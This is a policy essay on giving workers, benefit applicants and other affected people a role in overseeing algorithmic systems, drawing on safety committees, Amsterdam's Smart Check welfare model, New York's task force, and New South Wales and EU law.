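A committee member who presses a complaint takes a personal risk for a shared benefit. Replacing the conveyor guard at the packing plant makes all 60 workers safer, but if the manager resents the complaint, the worker who made it gets the worst shifts. Each worker may sensibly wait for someone else to speak, even when all of them want the guard replaced, and then nobody uses the right to raise a hazard.

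Most Canadian safety laws forbid employers from disciplining or threatening workers for refusing dangerous work or for doing committee work. Ontario also protects committee members from lawsuits over anything they do on the committee in good faith. In the 2015 construction study, unionised companies reported more injuries that required no time off work. This hints that workers who feel protected are less afraid to report injuries, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in the update.

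A ban on reprisals works best against an event that the worker can challenge, such as a dismissal, and is much less effective when the employer can just stop offering work. A casual education worker in Ferdosi's survey said, "if I say no too often, I stop getting calls". A temporary worker in manufacturing said that the committee did not invite agency staff on its inspections, although they did the same jobs as permanent staff. This worker avoided making trouble because "there were always more temps waiting". The fear of losing work can deter workers from speaking up even if no manager punishes anyone. Guaranteeing casual members their usual hours while they serve would help more than another rule against retaliation, because a worker could easily prove a breach.

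### Seats for people who are not employees

Benefit claimants, patients, tenants and job applicants are in a worse position than the temporary worker, because they usually have no union or workplace and often need something from the organisation they would be criticising. Companies that build AI also mostly don't consult them.

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared official advice with what companies do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and campaign groups. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving outsiders as a way to shift some decision-making power towards affected communities. Only 11% of the practitioners gave a similar reason for involving people. Their usual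 reasons were to understand users' needs and make the product easier to use.

Practitioners chose whom to involve based on those reasons. Typical users took part in 58% of the projects. While 32% of practitioners said their system affected people who don't use it, only 11% had involved any such people. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved members of the public. Practitioners who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group. Outsiders mostly tested prototypes or tried out the interface, after the company had settled the system's purpose. One interviewee described pressure from management to "try and get the answers that we want".

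Most of the survey's respondents came from a platform that pays research participants, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. The gap is large enough that better sampling would probably not close it. If a law required AI committees but let companies decide whom to invite, companies would probably fill them with customers.

Someone else would then have to fill the seats, and it isn't obvious who. Affected parties don't all want the same thing. For child welfare systems, *Which Humans?* (Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues, 2025) lists caseworkers, foster youth and foster families as people designers should involve, and a single representative could hardly speak for all three. There are four main ways to choose members, and the imaginary benefits agency illustrates the drawbacks of each.

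An election would give members the strongest claim to speak for applicants, and it comes closest to the rule for safety committees. But only the agency knows who the voters are, so it would have to run the ballot or give their addresses to someone who could. Candidates would have to tell strangers that they had applied for benefits. Many voters would have left the system before the committee's second meeting, and a tiny turnout would undermine the legitimacy the election was meant to provide. An election would be easier among tenants of one landlord, who share buildings and often stay for years. It seems close to hopeless for job applicants, who deal with an employer for a few weeks and are competing with one another.

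Advocacy groups could appoint members instead. A patients' organisation can follow the same hospital system for a decade, and if its money comes from elsewhere, it can antagonise the hospital without risking its funding. But it lacks a mandate, since most patients have never joined it and can't vote it out. It may also have made up its mind about the technology in advance. If the deployer decides which groups get a seat, much of the independence is lost.

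Random selection avoids that problem because nobody can fill the committee with allies. The European Commission already uses citizen panels to advise on policy. openresearch.amsterdam, an Amsterdam research platform, describes how members discuss proposals in groups of about 12 and then all together. Turnover is a weakness, because new members depend on whoever briefs them, usually the deployer, and leave at about the time they have learned enough to challenge it. A small committee can also miss small groups entirely. If 5% of applicants belong to a minority that the tool treats badly, the chance that six randomly chosen members include none of them is 0.95 to the power of 6, or about 74%. Reserving seats would fix this, but only for groups identified in advance.

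Finally, the deployer can appoint everyone itself. This is quick and can bring in people with the right knowledge. Rotterdam's Algoritmeadviesraad, a council that advises on algorithms, consists of academic experts, who are better equipped than most claimants to find a flaw in a model. The deployer can also keep useful members on for years. But the deployer decides who is useful, so a member who wants another term has a reason to please it.

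For a benefits agency, a mix of selection methods is probably best. Advocacy groups could fill most of the seats for continuity, and a lottery could fill the rest, with overlapping terms so that newcomers can learn from someone other than the agency. The agency should not choose anyone on the applicants' side. Amsterdam had a council with some of these features when it built a tool to screen welfare applications.

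### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's Participation Council advised the city on welfare and work programmes. The city ordinance that governed it, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), allowed up to 15 members. At least a third of the seats were for individual clients of these programmes. The others were for organisations that represented clients, with no more than one seat each. Sitting members nominated new ones, and the city's executive formally appointed them. The council was not fully a joint committee because officials had no seats, but it met the department's director every two months and the responsible alderman twice a year.

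The ordinance also required the city to ensure that clients suffered no disadvantage in their dealings with the department because they were, or had been, members. This mattered because the department could demand a recipient's bank records and, in some cases, visit their home without warning.

In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an account by journalists who obtained the model through a records request, describes how it worked. Normally a caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who found no wrongdoing more than half the time. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first step. The model calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and any earlier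 benefits. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more errors. Because the city built the model itself, the council could talk directly to the developer, unlike the applicants at the imaginary agency.

City staff presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021. Other advisers, including the city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, approved it. The council did not, and in March 2022 it advised the city to stop. openresearch.amsterdam records three objections:

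- The model used variables such as year of birth, and treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregular applications was disproportionate. The council's letter put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.
- The city was using algorithms on its citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The city responded to the first objection by removing age and other variables that might introduce bias. It also took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, then continued with the project. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, thought the full council would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. The council stopped taking part after about six months, which was understandable but badly timed. When the city's first serious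 bias test, in May 2022, found evidence of discrimination, the people who had warned about it were no longer involved.

For that test, the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions. The table combines the journalists' account with the more technical one in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, and shows whom each kind of screening was more likely to flag wrongly.

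| Screening | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants | Women |
| First model, 2022 test | Non-Dutch applicants, by 30%; non-Western nationals almost twice as likely as Western | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, same test | Western and non-Western nationals about equal | Men, as before |
| Corrected model, 2023 pilot | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22% |

These results depend on what counts as fair. The city compared the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. In one set of results for the original model, this was 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch ones, so the model looked biased against non-Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33% of the non-Dutch applicants and 40% of the Dutch ones, so by that measure it was biased against Dutch applicants. When groups differ in how often their applications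 need investigation, improving one measure generally makes another worse. The city chose its measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, which was sensible. But benefit recipients have as much to contribute as data scientists to a decision about who should bear that burden.

To correct the model, the city gave less weight in training to past cases in which an applicant with a non-Western nationality had needed investigation, and more weight to similar cases involving applicants with a Western nationality. This nearly closed the gap between those two groups, but a gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who was informally advising the city, warned that the model could still treat women with a migration background unfairly even if it treated migrants as a whole equally.

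The pilot ran from spring to late summer 2023 and used nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, as the last row of the table shows. Some of this may have been chance. If the model wrongly flagged a hypothetical 10% of applicants, and half the applicants were women, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large nearly one time in five. A higher error rate would make chance a less likely explanation.

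Accounts of the model's accuracy also conflict. The journalists found that it flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed a closer look. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Neither finding on accuracy is secure, because Lighthouse Reports had to rely on totals calculated by the city, and the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results. There was also no side-by-side comparison, according to Lighthouse Reports, because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. In both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination.

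De Zwart formally recommended ending the project in early November 2023. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He said afterwards that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, said the council had always maintained that the existing system was discriminatory too.

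openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with a "crucial role" in the model's development. That is fair for the choice of variables, where the Participation Council got changes that the other advisers apparently had not. It had much less influence over whether to use the model at all, a decision that lay with the city's politicians. They ended the project 20 months after the council had advised them to, because of the test results and the political risk of ignoring them. Independent members made the council willing to object, but nothing obliged the city to wait until it had answered them.

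The city abolished the council soon afterwards, in January 2024, on the ground that an evaluation had found the system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam*, 2024). The decision doesn't mention Smart Check and there is no evidence of a connection, although the timing looks suspicious. For about a year, the city consulted client organisations without a standing council.

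The replacement council gives the city more control over membership. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the executive recruited and appointed all the first members and appoints the chair. For later vacancies, a selection panel nominates candidates, and the executive chooses half of that panel. The executive can also remove a member for "weighty reasons". Nobody who served on the old council may join, which brings in new people but excludes everyone who dealt with Smart Check as a member. In October 2025, Gemeente Amsterdam's *wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) opened seats to people the executive considers to have relevant experience or expertise. The council has up to 12 seats, and the aim is to keep at least six for clients and their organisations.

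Some of these changes may make the new council work better, since the city must also give it more practical support. But the new ordinance has no equivalent of the old clause against disadvantaging members. General rules against the misuse of official power still apply, though a recipient who wants to criticise the city's next fraud model can no longer cite a specific promise of protection.

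## What a committee has the right to see

Amsterdam's Participation Council could object to Smart Check's use of age because city staff had presented the plan to it. The council depended on the city's willingness to share that information. Safety committees have firmer rights to information, which work well for chemicals and machines but less well for software.

### Why the safety rights work

Suppose the packing plant buys a solvent to clean its conveyor belts. In Canada and the United States, the supplier must label the drum and provide a safety data sheet, which has 16 standard sections on topics such as ingredients, dangers, safe handling and first aid. Workers can read it before anyone opens the drum. The supplier can give every customer the same sheet because the solvent's properties don't depend on who buys it.

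Injury records work because people usually know when a machine has hurt them. Someone writes down the date, the task and the injury, and a committee that reads a year of entries may notice that most of the hand injuries happened at the same conveyor. Ontario's committees can also partly check the employer's records by asking the province's workers' compensation board for an annual summary of the employer's injuries, which comes from the board's own files.

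Inspections work because many physical hazards are visible. A worker member who walks through the plant can see a loose guard that nobody has written down. A member who accompanies a government inspector can also hear what managers tell the inspector and correct it. Ontario also lets a worker member attend the start of workplace testing, such as air sampling, if the member believes this is necessary to make the results valid. If the plant has switched off half its cleaning lines that day, the member can point this out before anyone relies on the results.

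The benefits agency's screening tool meets few of these conditions. Its error rate depends partly on who applies, so test results from another city may not hold locally. Applicants often can't tell that it has harmed them. A committee member who looks at a caseworker's screen will see a score or recommendation, with no sign of whether it is right.

### The equivalent records for an AI system

An AI committee would therefore need a wider set of records. The table lists the main ones, each with the closest equivalent a safety committee might see.

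| Record | Safety equivalent | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of systems | List of hazardous products on site | Which decisions involve AI at all | Whether any system does harm |
| Purpose and data sources | Safety data sheet | Use for something the developer never intended; data that stand in for age or ethnicity | How often the system is wrong |
| Test results by group | Air sampling | Unequal error rates | Errors since the test |
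| Decision logs | Exposure records | What the system recommended in each case and what staff then did | Which decisions were wrong |
| Override and complaint rates | Reports of near misses | Where staff or applicants distrust the system | Errors that nobody noticed |
| Incident reports | Injury records | Serious failures and the response to them | Small harms spread over many people |
| Notice of updates | Notice of a new machine | When old test results may no longer apply | Whether the change helped |

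Some of these records are easy to misread. If caseworkers override only 1% of the tool's recommendations, the tool may be excellent, or the caseworkers may be too busy to check it. The committee can find out which only if someone rechecks a random sample of the recommendations that caseworkers accepted.

When test results are broken down by group, the direction of the bias can depend on the measure, as with Smart Check. A committee that receives a single fairness score has in effect let someone else choose the measure. It should instead ask for counts of how many people in each group the system flagged, how many it didn't, and how often it was wrong in each case, so that members can calculate whichever measure they think matters.

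Notice of updates is probably the easiest item on the list to provide, and the easiest to forget. Safe Work Australia, which develops the country's model safety laws, issued guidance on workplace AI in July 2026. According to *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace*, a report in the trade magazine Food Processing, the guidance treats changes to an existing AI system as able to introduce or alter risks, just as a new system can. The benefits agency would therefore need to test its tool again after each update.

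A right to see records is also of little use if nobody keeps them. In the Australian state of New South Wales, the *Work Health and Safety Act 2011* requires a business to give its safety committee access to information "that the person has" about workplace hazards and workers' health and safety, where the "person" is the business. A business that never measured its tool's error rate can comply by saying it has no such information. The law therefore protects businesses that avoid checking better than those that check. An AI committee would also need the business to have a duty to keep records, like the exposure records that Ham wanted for miners.

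### New York's missing list

New York City showed what can happen when a review body lacks even the first item in the table. In 2017 city council member James Vacca proposed that city agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or police people. The council instead passed a milder measure, Local Law 49 of 2018, which created a task force to recommend how the city should manage its automated decision systems, including how to find out whether a system harmed some groups disproportionately and how to explain decisions to the people affected.

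The mayor announced the members in May 2018. They included city officials, academics and advocates, so the task force had some features of a joint committee. But the law gave it no power to make agencies answer questions. The law also stated that it did not require anyone to disclose proprietary information, or information whose release would interfere with law enforcement.

Nearly a year later, in April 2019, task force members Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist, and Solon Barocas, a researcher on fairness in machine learning, told the city council that the task force still had no list of the systems it was supposed to consider. They had asked for detailed examples but had not received enough to work with. Members and officials also spent months arguing over what counted as an automated decision system, because a broad definition might include ordinary spreadsheets.

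The task force's report, published in November 2019, made general recommendations about how the city should organise its oversight but included no inventory of the city's algorithmic systems. The members had the expertise to do better, and several had spent their careers on these questions, but they could not say which systems most needed attention because they didn't know which ones the city used. A law passed after the task force had finished made agencies report their algorithmic tools every year.

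City officials had reason to object to a broad definition, since an agency that has to list every formula in every spreadsheet will produce a list that nobody reads. But before the definition was settled, the council could have required a rough list of, say, every system that affects benefits, policing, schooling or child welfare, and let the task force decide what to leave out. Agencies would have needed some weeks to compile the list, and the task force had about 18 months.

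### How many cases it takes

Even a committee with a full inventory may have to rely on what members and applicants have noticed if it cannot see pooled records. Such observations are close to useless for detecting a difference between groups.

Suppose members suspect that the agency's tool is wrong in 4% of cases in one group and 2% in another. They want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, which statisticians call 80% power. They also accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if the two rates are really the same. The usual formula for the number of cases needed in each group is:

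n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The two error rates, p₁ and p₂, are 0.04 and 0.02. The first part comes to about 7.85 and the bracket to 0.058. Multiplying them and dividing by 0.0004 gives about 1,140 cases per group, or 2,280 in all.

If the worse-treated group makes up 5% of applicants, a caseworker who handles 40 decisions a day would see two people from that group a day, and would need 570 working days to see 1,140 of them. The whole agency makes 5,000 decisions a day, so its logs would contain enough cases within a week.

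A small sample can also mislead. If the committee checked 100 cases from each group, there would be about a 27% chance that the group with double the error rate showed no more errors than the other. The agency could then truthfully report that a check had found no sign of a problem. Smaller differences need far more cases, about 3,820 per group to distinguish 3% from 2% with the same confidence. A committee that compares many groups can also expect about one false alarm for every 20 comparisons, even if the tool treats everyone alike.

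Someone also has to check whether each decision was right, which the logs don't show. At ten minutes a case, an invented but plausible figure, checking 2,280 cases would take 380 hours, or about ten weeks of one person's time. An agency has the staff for this, but a volunteer committee member couldn't do it, which is one reason committees need paid experts.

A single complaint can still prove that the tool has a fault. If an applicant's letter shows that the tool read a missing payslip as an income of zero, an engineer may be able to fix the error the same day. But the letter can't show how common the error is or whom it mostly affects.

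### Documents on request and access to the system

A committee can get this information by asking for documents or by having someone examine the system directly on its behalf. Documents are cheaper and usually enough for an inventory, a summary of complaints or a test report. But the agency chooses what to write down and how to describe it, and members can only ask about things they already suspect.

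Direct access is the closest equivalent to walking through the plant, because it lets a representative test the system. For example, a representative could enter the same invented application twice, changing only the applicant's postcode, and see whether the score changes. If it does, they have learned something that may not appear in any document, perhaps because nobody at the agency knew it.

Direct access to the system can't replace access to the logs. It shows how today's version treats invented cases, but little about how last month's version treated real ones or what caseworkers did with the scores. A representative with two hours at a terminal also can't produce the 1,140 checked cases per group. A committee that could have only one kind of access should probably choose the logs, since most of the harm from a screening tool is likely to be statistical.

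### New South Wales's Digital Work Systems Act

New South Wales is the first Australian state to legislate specifically for direct access of this kind. The law followed a parliamentary committee's inquiry into technological change at work, which reported in 2022 after 53 submissions and seven hearings, according to the NSW Government. The *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025* passed on 12 February 2026 and became law six days later, according to NSW Parliament's record.

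The Act defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". An earlier draft also included software, but legislators removed the word to meet concerns that it would cover email, according to Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*. The law firm thinks the definition is still very wide. The concern about email is the same as New York's spreadsheet argument, though here it didn't stop the law from passing.

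Businesses have a new duty to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that the way a digital work system allocates work doesn't endanger workers. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), in a version from shortly before the final amendments, lists four risks that a business must consider: excessive workloads, excessive performance metrics, excessive surveillance and unlawful discrimination.

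The right to inspect belongs to union officials with a safety entry permit, not to the safety committee. An official needs prescribed training and a second permit under industrial relations law. Before entering, the official must reasonably suspect a breach of safety law that relates to or affects a "relevant worker", meaning someone at the workplace who belongs to the union or is eligible to join it. A union can therefore inspect a workplace where it has no members yet. No one has such a right on behalf of benefit applicants.

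Officials already had a right to inspect "any work system" relevant to a suspected breach. The new power lets them require the business to provide "reasonable assistance" to access and inspect a digital work system. This change is important because a right to inspect a password-protected system is of little use if the business doesn't have to give officials access.

What counts as assistance is less clear. Pinsent Masons' *NSW becomes first Australian state to regulate digital safety risks* quotes the speech that introduced the bill, which described assistance as letting the official inspect the system "or providing an explanation of how the system functions". Pinsent Masons, another law firm, expects assistance to include system data, explanations and demonstrations. If an explanation alone is enough, a business can refuse to let the official inspect the system.

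The official must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice before inspecting software. This requirement, added by a late amendment, makes software harder to inspect than a machine. In an ordinary inspection of a suspected breach, the official normally gives notice as soon as practicable after entering, and need not give it at all if it would defeat the purpose of the visit. Two days is enough time for an employer to loosen a performance target and tighten it again after the inspection. Employers have a fair reason for wanting notice, since the person who understands the rostering system may work in another city. Requiring businesses to preserve the settings and logs from the moment they receive notice would address both concerns.

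A business that refuses without a reasonable excuse faces a civil penalty, and it has to produce evidence of the excuse. The maximum, which the bill took from the parent Act, is 121 penalty units for an individual and 607 for a company. A unit is worth A$128.36 in 2026–27, according to Safe Work Australia's *Jurisdictional Comparison Table* (2026), so the maximums are A$15,531 and A$77,914. Mallesons and Pinsent Masons give A$13,310 and A$66,770, which correspond to A$110 a unit, but the safety Act has its own, higher value. Even A$77,914 is modest for a large company, which can be penalised A$389,700 for ignoring a government inspector's improvement notice.

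The power can't start until at least a month after SafeWork NSW publishes guidelines on how officials may use it, according to the regulator's summary, *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*. The regulator must consult the public first. As of June 2026, its *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* described two rounds of consultation with selected groups, followed by four to six weeks of public comment on a draft. The regulator had not yet issued the guidelines, so nobody could use the power.

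Mallesons reads the delay as barring officials from entering a workplace to inspect digital systems until guidelines cover it. SafeWork NSW, the regulator, says the older right to inspect already includes digital systems and that only the right to assistance is new. The regulator's reading seems better, since the bill left the older right in place.

The power may also be removed before anyone has used it much. The conservative coalition, which was in opposition when the bill passed, has promised to repeal the changes if it wins the next state election, due in March 2027. The Act also requires a review after 12 months, and another if the national model laws start to cover the same subject. That second review has become more likely. In October 2026, a review of the model laws called for a national strategy on AI at work, according to *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace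 risks* (2026), a statement by the ACTU, Australia's union federation.

A deeper difficulty is that an official needs grounds for suspicion before using the new power, yet workers often can't see how a digital system operates, which was one of the government's reasons for creating it. This is manageable for overwork, because warehouse staff who skip breaks to meet an automated target know they are doing so, and their accounts should be enough. Discrimination is much harder, because nobody on the warehouse floor can see a 4% error rate. If tribunals expected statistical evidence before entry, officials would already need the data they were entering to get. Lander & Rogers' *NSW's new digital work systems laws* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that officials may suspect breaches too readily. Regular reports to the safety committee would ease both problems, because an official could cite a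 reported figure as grounds for suspicion.

### What European law requires

The European Union has two relevant laws, both from 2024. The better known, the AI Act, entitles workers to less information. Before using a high-risk AI system at work, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives that the workers will be subject to it. High-risk systems include those that filter job applications, monitor performance or allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits.

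Under this duty, workers' representatives learn that the system exists but get no right to see test results or logs. The employer may well have some of that information, because the developer's instructions must describe the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. The Act doesn't require the employer to share those figures. Sharing them would take almost no effort, so this is one of the easier gaps to close.

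The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for those used in employment. On that timetable, employers' duty to tell workers about such a system would begin more than three years after the Act was adopted.

The platform work directive covers far fewer people, mainly couriers, drivers and others who find work through apps, but it gives them much more information. Platforms must disclose which data they collect, which kinds of decisions their automated systems make or support, and the main factors in those decisions and their relative importance. They must also give the grounds for suspending or closing an account. Workers' representatives get this information in detail, and platforms must provide it before they introduce changes that affect working conditions. Neither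 the AI Act nor the New South Wales law requires notice of updates in this form.

Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated decisions on workers at least every two years, involve workers' representatives, and share the results with them. This partly solves the problem of records that don't exist, because the platform has to produce them. But two years is a long time for software that may change every week. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so hardly anyone has experience of it yet. Like the New South Wales Act, it also leaves out some of those the system affects, such as restaurants that lose orders because an app ranks them lower.

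### Secrecy, privacy and security

Businesses object to these rights mainly because of what else a representative might see. Greenwood (2026), writing for Business NSW, an industry group, warns in *New Digital Work Systems Laws* that "what is seen can't be unseen". Some building firms run everything through one portal, so an official who came to check rosters might also discover the firm's profit margin on wages, or that an expensive concrete pour is due the next morning. The second example is a good one, since a union in a dispute could presumably time a stoppage to do the most damage.

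Business NSW proposed limiting access to government inspectors, noting in *HEAVY‑HANDED AI RULES SET TO SLUG NSW BUSINESS* that the state had just appointed 51 new ones. Inspectors have no stake in wage negotiations, so this would address the problem of the concrete pour. But there are few inspectors for a whole state. The law firm Holding Redlich reports that SafeWork NSW has committed to about 20 specialist inspectors for psychological risks, and digital systems will be only part of their work. If only inspectors had access, most systems would never be inspected. Inspectors would also still need someone to tell them where to inspect.

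Supporters reply that the law is narrower than its critics suggest. The Policymaker's *Digitisation, not dehumanisation* argues that it doesn't give unions "free rein" over sensitive technology, since access depends on a safety concern and on the guidelines. The parent Act already lets officials use information from an inspection only for the inquiry or to fix the suspected breach, with exceptions such as preventing a serious risk to someone's health or reporting unlawful activity. L&E Global (2026), an alliance of employment law firms, notes that penalties for misuse still apply. These rules answer the worry about leaks fairly well, but they don't fully answer Greenwood, because an official who knows the margin on wages is unlikely to forget it during the next pay negotiation.

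The better answer to Greenwood is to control what the representative sees. The business could provide a read-only account limited to the rostering functions, or a copy of the system without the financial data. A member of staff could sit beside the representative, as a manager would on a tour of the plant. But this lets the business learn exactly what the representative is looking for, so staff should not sit in on the representative's private conversations with workers.

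Chemical safety rules have dealt with trade secrets for decades. In the United States, a manufacturer may leave a secret ingredient's name off the safety data sheet, but it must still disclose the ingredient's dangers. If a worker needs emergency treatment, the manufacturer must tell the doctor or nurse the name immediately. In other cases, health professionals, workers and their representatives can obtain it by explaining in writing why they need it and agreeing to keep it confidential. An AI developer could similarly keep its source code and exact weightings secret while disclosing error rates by group. The argument for secrecy is weakest for error rates, because a competitor can't use them to rebuild the tool.

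Privacy is a more serious objection for the benefits agency than for the solvent supplier, because the agency's decision logs contain incomes, illnesses and family circumstances. Under the New South Wales Act, a business may show its safety committee personal or medical information about a worker only if the worker consents or could not reasonably be identified from it. The same rule would suit applicants. Removing names may not be enough, since a table with one row for "single father, wheelchair user" identifies someone in a small town. Committee members could work from totals with the smallest groups merged, while an outside expert under a duty of confidentiality checks the individual records.

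The agency might also argue that people who know how the tool works will cheat it. This is sometimes true, and it is a reason to protect thresholds and weightings. If applicants learned that the tool never flags claims below a certain amount, some would claim slightly less. But an inventory, an error rate or the number of complaints wouldn't help anyone to cheat, so this argument doesn't justify withholding them.

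Confidentiality can also go too far. A representative who learns that the tool is wrong twice as often for one group can't do the job if they aren't allowed to tell that group. Applicants will also find it hard to judge whether their representative is doing the job well. The duty of confidentiality should cover code, personal records and commercial figures, but leave members free to publish what they learn about harm. Members and the agency should agree on these limits before members receive any documents, because once there is a bad result, the agency will have a strong reason to call it confidential.

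## Training, paid time and outside experts

A committee with access to decision logs still needs someone who can understand them. On most safety committees that person is likely to be a manager, because managers tend to be better trained and, in Ontario's 1986 survey, mostly knew the safety law better too. This difference, the expertise gap, gives managers influence beyond their votes. According to Bernard, members thought management had more influence on 25 to 35% of the committees, and workers had more on only about 10%.

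Suppose the benefits agency's committee has four managers and four caseworkers, and complaints about the screening tool are rising. An analyst who works for the managers writes the paper for the next meeting, so the managers' side chooses the subject, the measure and the options. The paper gives a single error rate of 2% and offers two options, leaving the tool alone or adjusting its threshold slightly. The caseworkers have enough votes to block either one. But they can't vote for an option that nobody has written up, such as switching the tool off for self-employed applicants, whose irregular income it may misread. If a caseworker suggests this, the analyst may reply that it would take six months, and nobody on the caseworkers' side can tell whether that's true.

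Closing the gap doesn't necessarily hurt the managers. In the Ontario survey, both sides tended to rate committees as somewhat more successful where workers had more influence. Bernard explains that management still decides what to do with a recommendation, so a stronger worker side mostly adds information.

### One week of training or three

Ontario's main remedy was compulsory training. According to the 1986 study, a committee without proper training and support leads "not to self-regulation, but rather self-deception". In 1990 the province amended its safety law to require at least one worker member and one management member of each committee to become certified. The employer had to pay for the course, the materials and the members' wages while they attended. A new agency run jointly by employers and unions would design the programme.

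The agency's board agreed on nearly everything, including a 300-page manual and who would teach the course, but not on how long the course should last. Employers wanted one week and unions wanted at least three. A majority eventually voted for a compromise that varied by industry, with one, two or three weeks of teaching plus two or three days in the workplace. Five of the nine employer members resigned, saying the provincial government, which had close ties to the unions, was forcing the compromise on employers. The agency found replacements and launched the programme in April 1993, aiming to train about 100,000 people.

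Cost was a real issue, since a firm with 20 workers would lose one of them for three weeks. But the two sides also disagreed about what a committee member needs to know. The unions' training centre taught "strategies for change" and collective bargaining. The main employers' safety association considered these topics political, and the joint curriculum left them out. A certified worker would therefore learn how to find a hazard but less about how to get a reluctant employer to fix it. The employers' associations also received most of the public money for safety training, $41.7 million in 1991 compared with $6.9 million for the unions' centre. Ontario's certification course now takes about five days, close to the week that employers wanted.

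Few researchers have evaluated committee training, so it is hard to say whether a longer course would have produced better committees. *The Design and Evaluation of a Joint Health and Safety Committee Education* (Ostry and Yassi, 2004) examined a one-day workshop for healthcare committees in British Columbia, which managers and workers from the same committee attended together. Seven to fifteen months later, interviewers asked 617 of the trainees to rate their committee as it was before and after the workshop. The table shows some of their answers.

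| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High understanding of the committee's role | 23% | 73% |
| High ability to identify hazards | 32% | 72% |
| High level of cooperation | 60% | 78% |
| Knew the facility's injury rate | 63% | 70% |
| Committee made recommendations on hazards | 90% | 90% |

The first three rows show very large gains for a single day's training, but they also depend most on how people felt. On the more factual questions the gains were small, and committees met no more often than before. Interviewers asked for the before and after ratings in the same phone call, so trainees who liked the workshop could have rated the past too low. Members who had left their committee took no part, and there was no comparison group. The workshop probably helped people understand their role, which is worth a day, but the study can't show that it made the hospitals safer. The University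 of British Columbia's review of the wider literature also found few evidence-based details on how to put training and other measures into practice.

Trained members also need time. Ontario's 1990 amendments guaranteed worker members at least one paid hour to prepare for each meeting. That may be enough to read the minutes and look up a solvent, but comparing two groups of benefit applicants takes 380 hours of checking. A member with one paid hour a month would need about 32 years to do it.

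Even three weeks of training won't make a committee member a statistician, so a course for an AI committee could more usefully teach members what to ask about any figure the agency gives them, such as which cases the test included, who decided what counted as an error, and whether the tool has changed since. Paying for this much training shouldn't be controversial. The *Muster Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (vbw, 2026), a model workplace agreement from an association of Bavarian employers, already provides for AI training in paid hours at the employer's expense and opens it to works council members.

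### An expert whom the employer pays for

Committee members who can't do the technical work themselves can bring in someone who can. Quebec's 1979 safety law let a joint committee choose a doctor to run the workplace's health services and to prepare and monitor a health plan. The committee had to pick a doctor whom a designated hospital or community health department had approved. The employer paid, and the doctor sat on the committee without a vote.

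In Quebec, the employer and the workers each have one vote on the choice of doctor, so the employer cannot install a friendly doctor without the workers' agreement, and the workers cannot hire an unqualified activist. Bernard doesn't report whether the doctors reduced disease. An AI committee could use the same method to choose a statistician from a list approved by a university or regulator.

Germany has gone further for AI. Its Works Constitution Act has let works councils call in outside experts since 1972, but under section 80(3) a council must need the expert to do its job properly and must agree on the details with the employer. The courts have interpreted "need" strictly. In a 1987 decision reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe, the Federal Labour Court refused a council outside experts on its company's data processing systems. The court said the council first had to use its right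 to information to find out for itself whether the systems could monitor employees.

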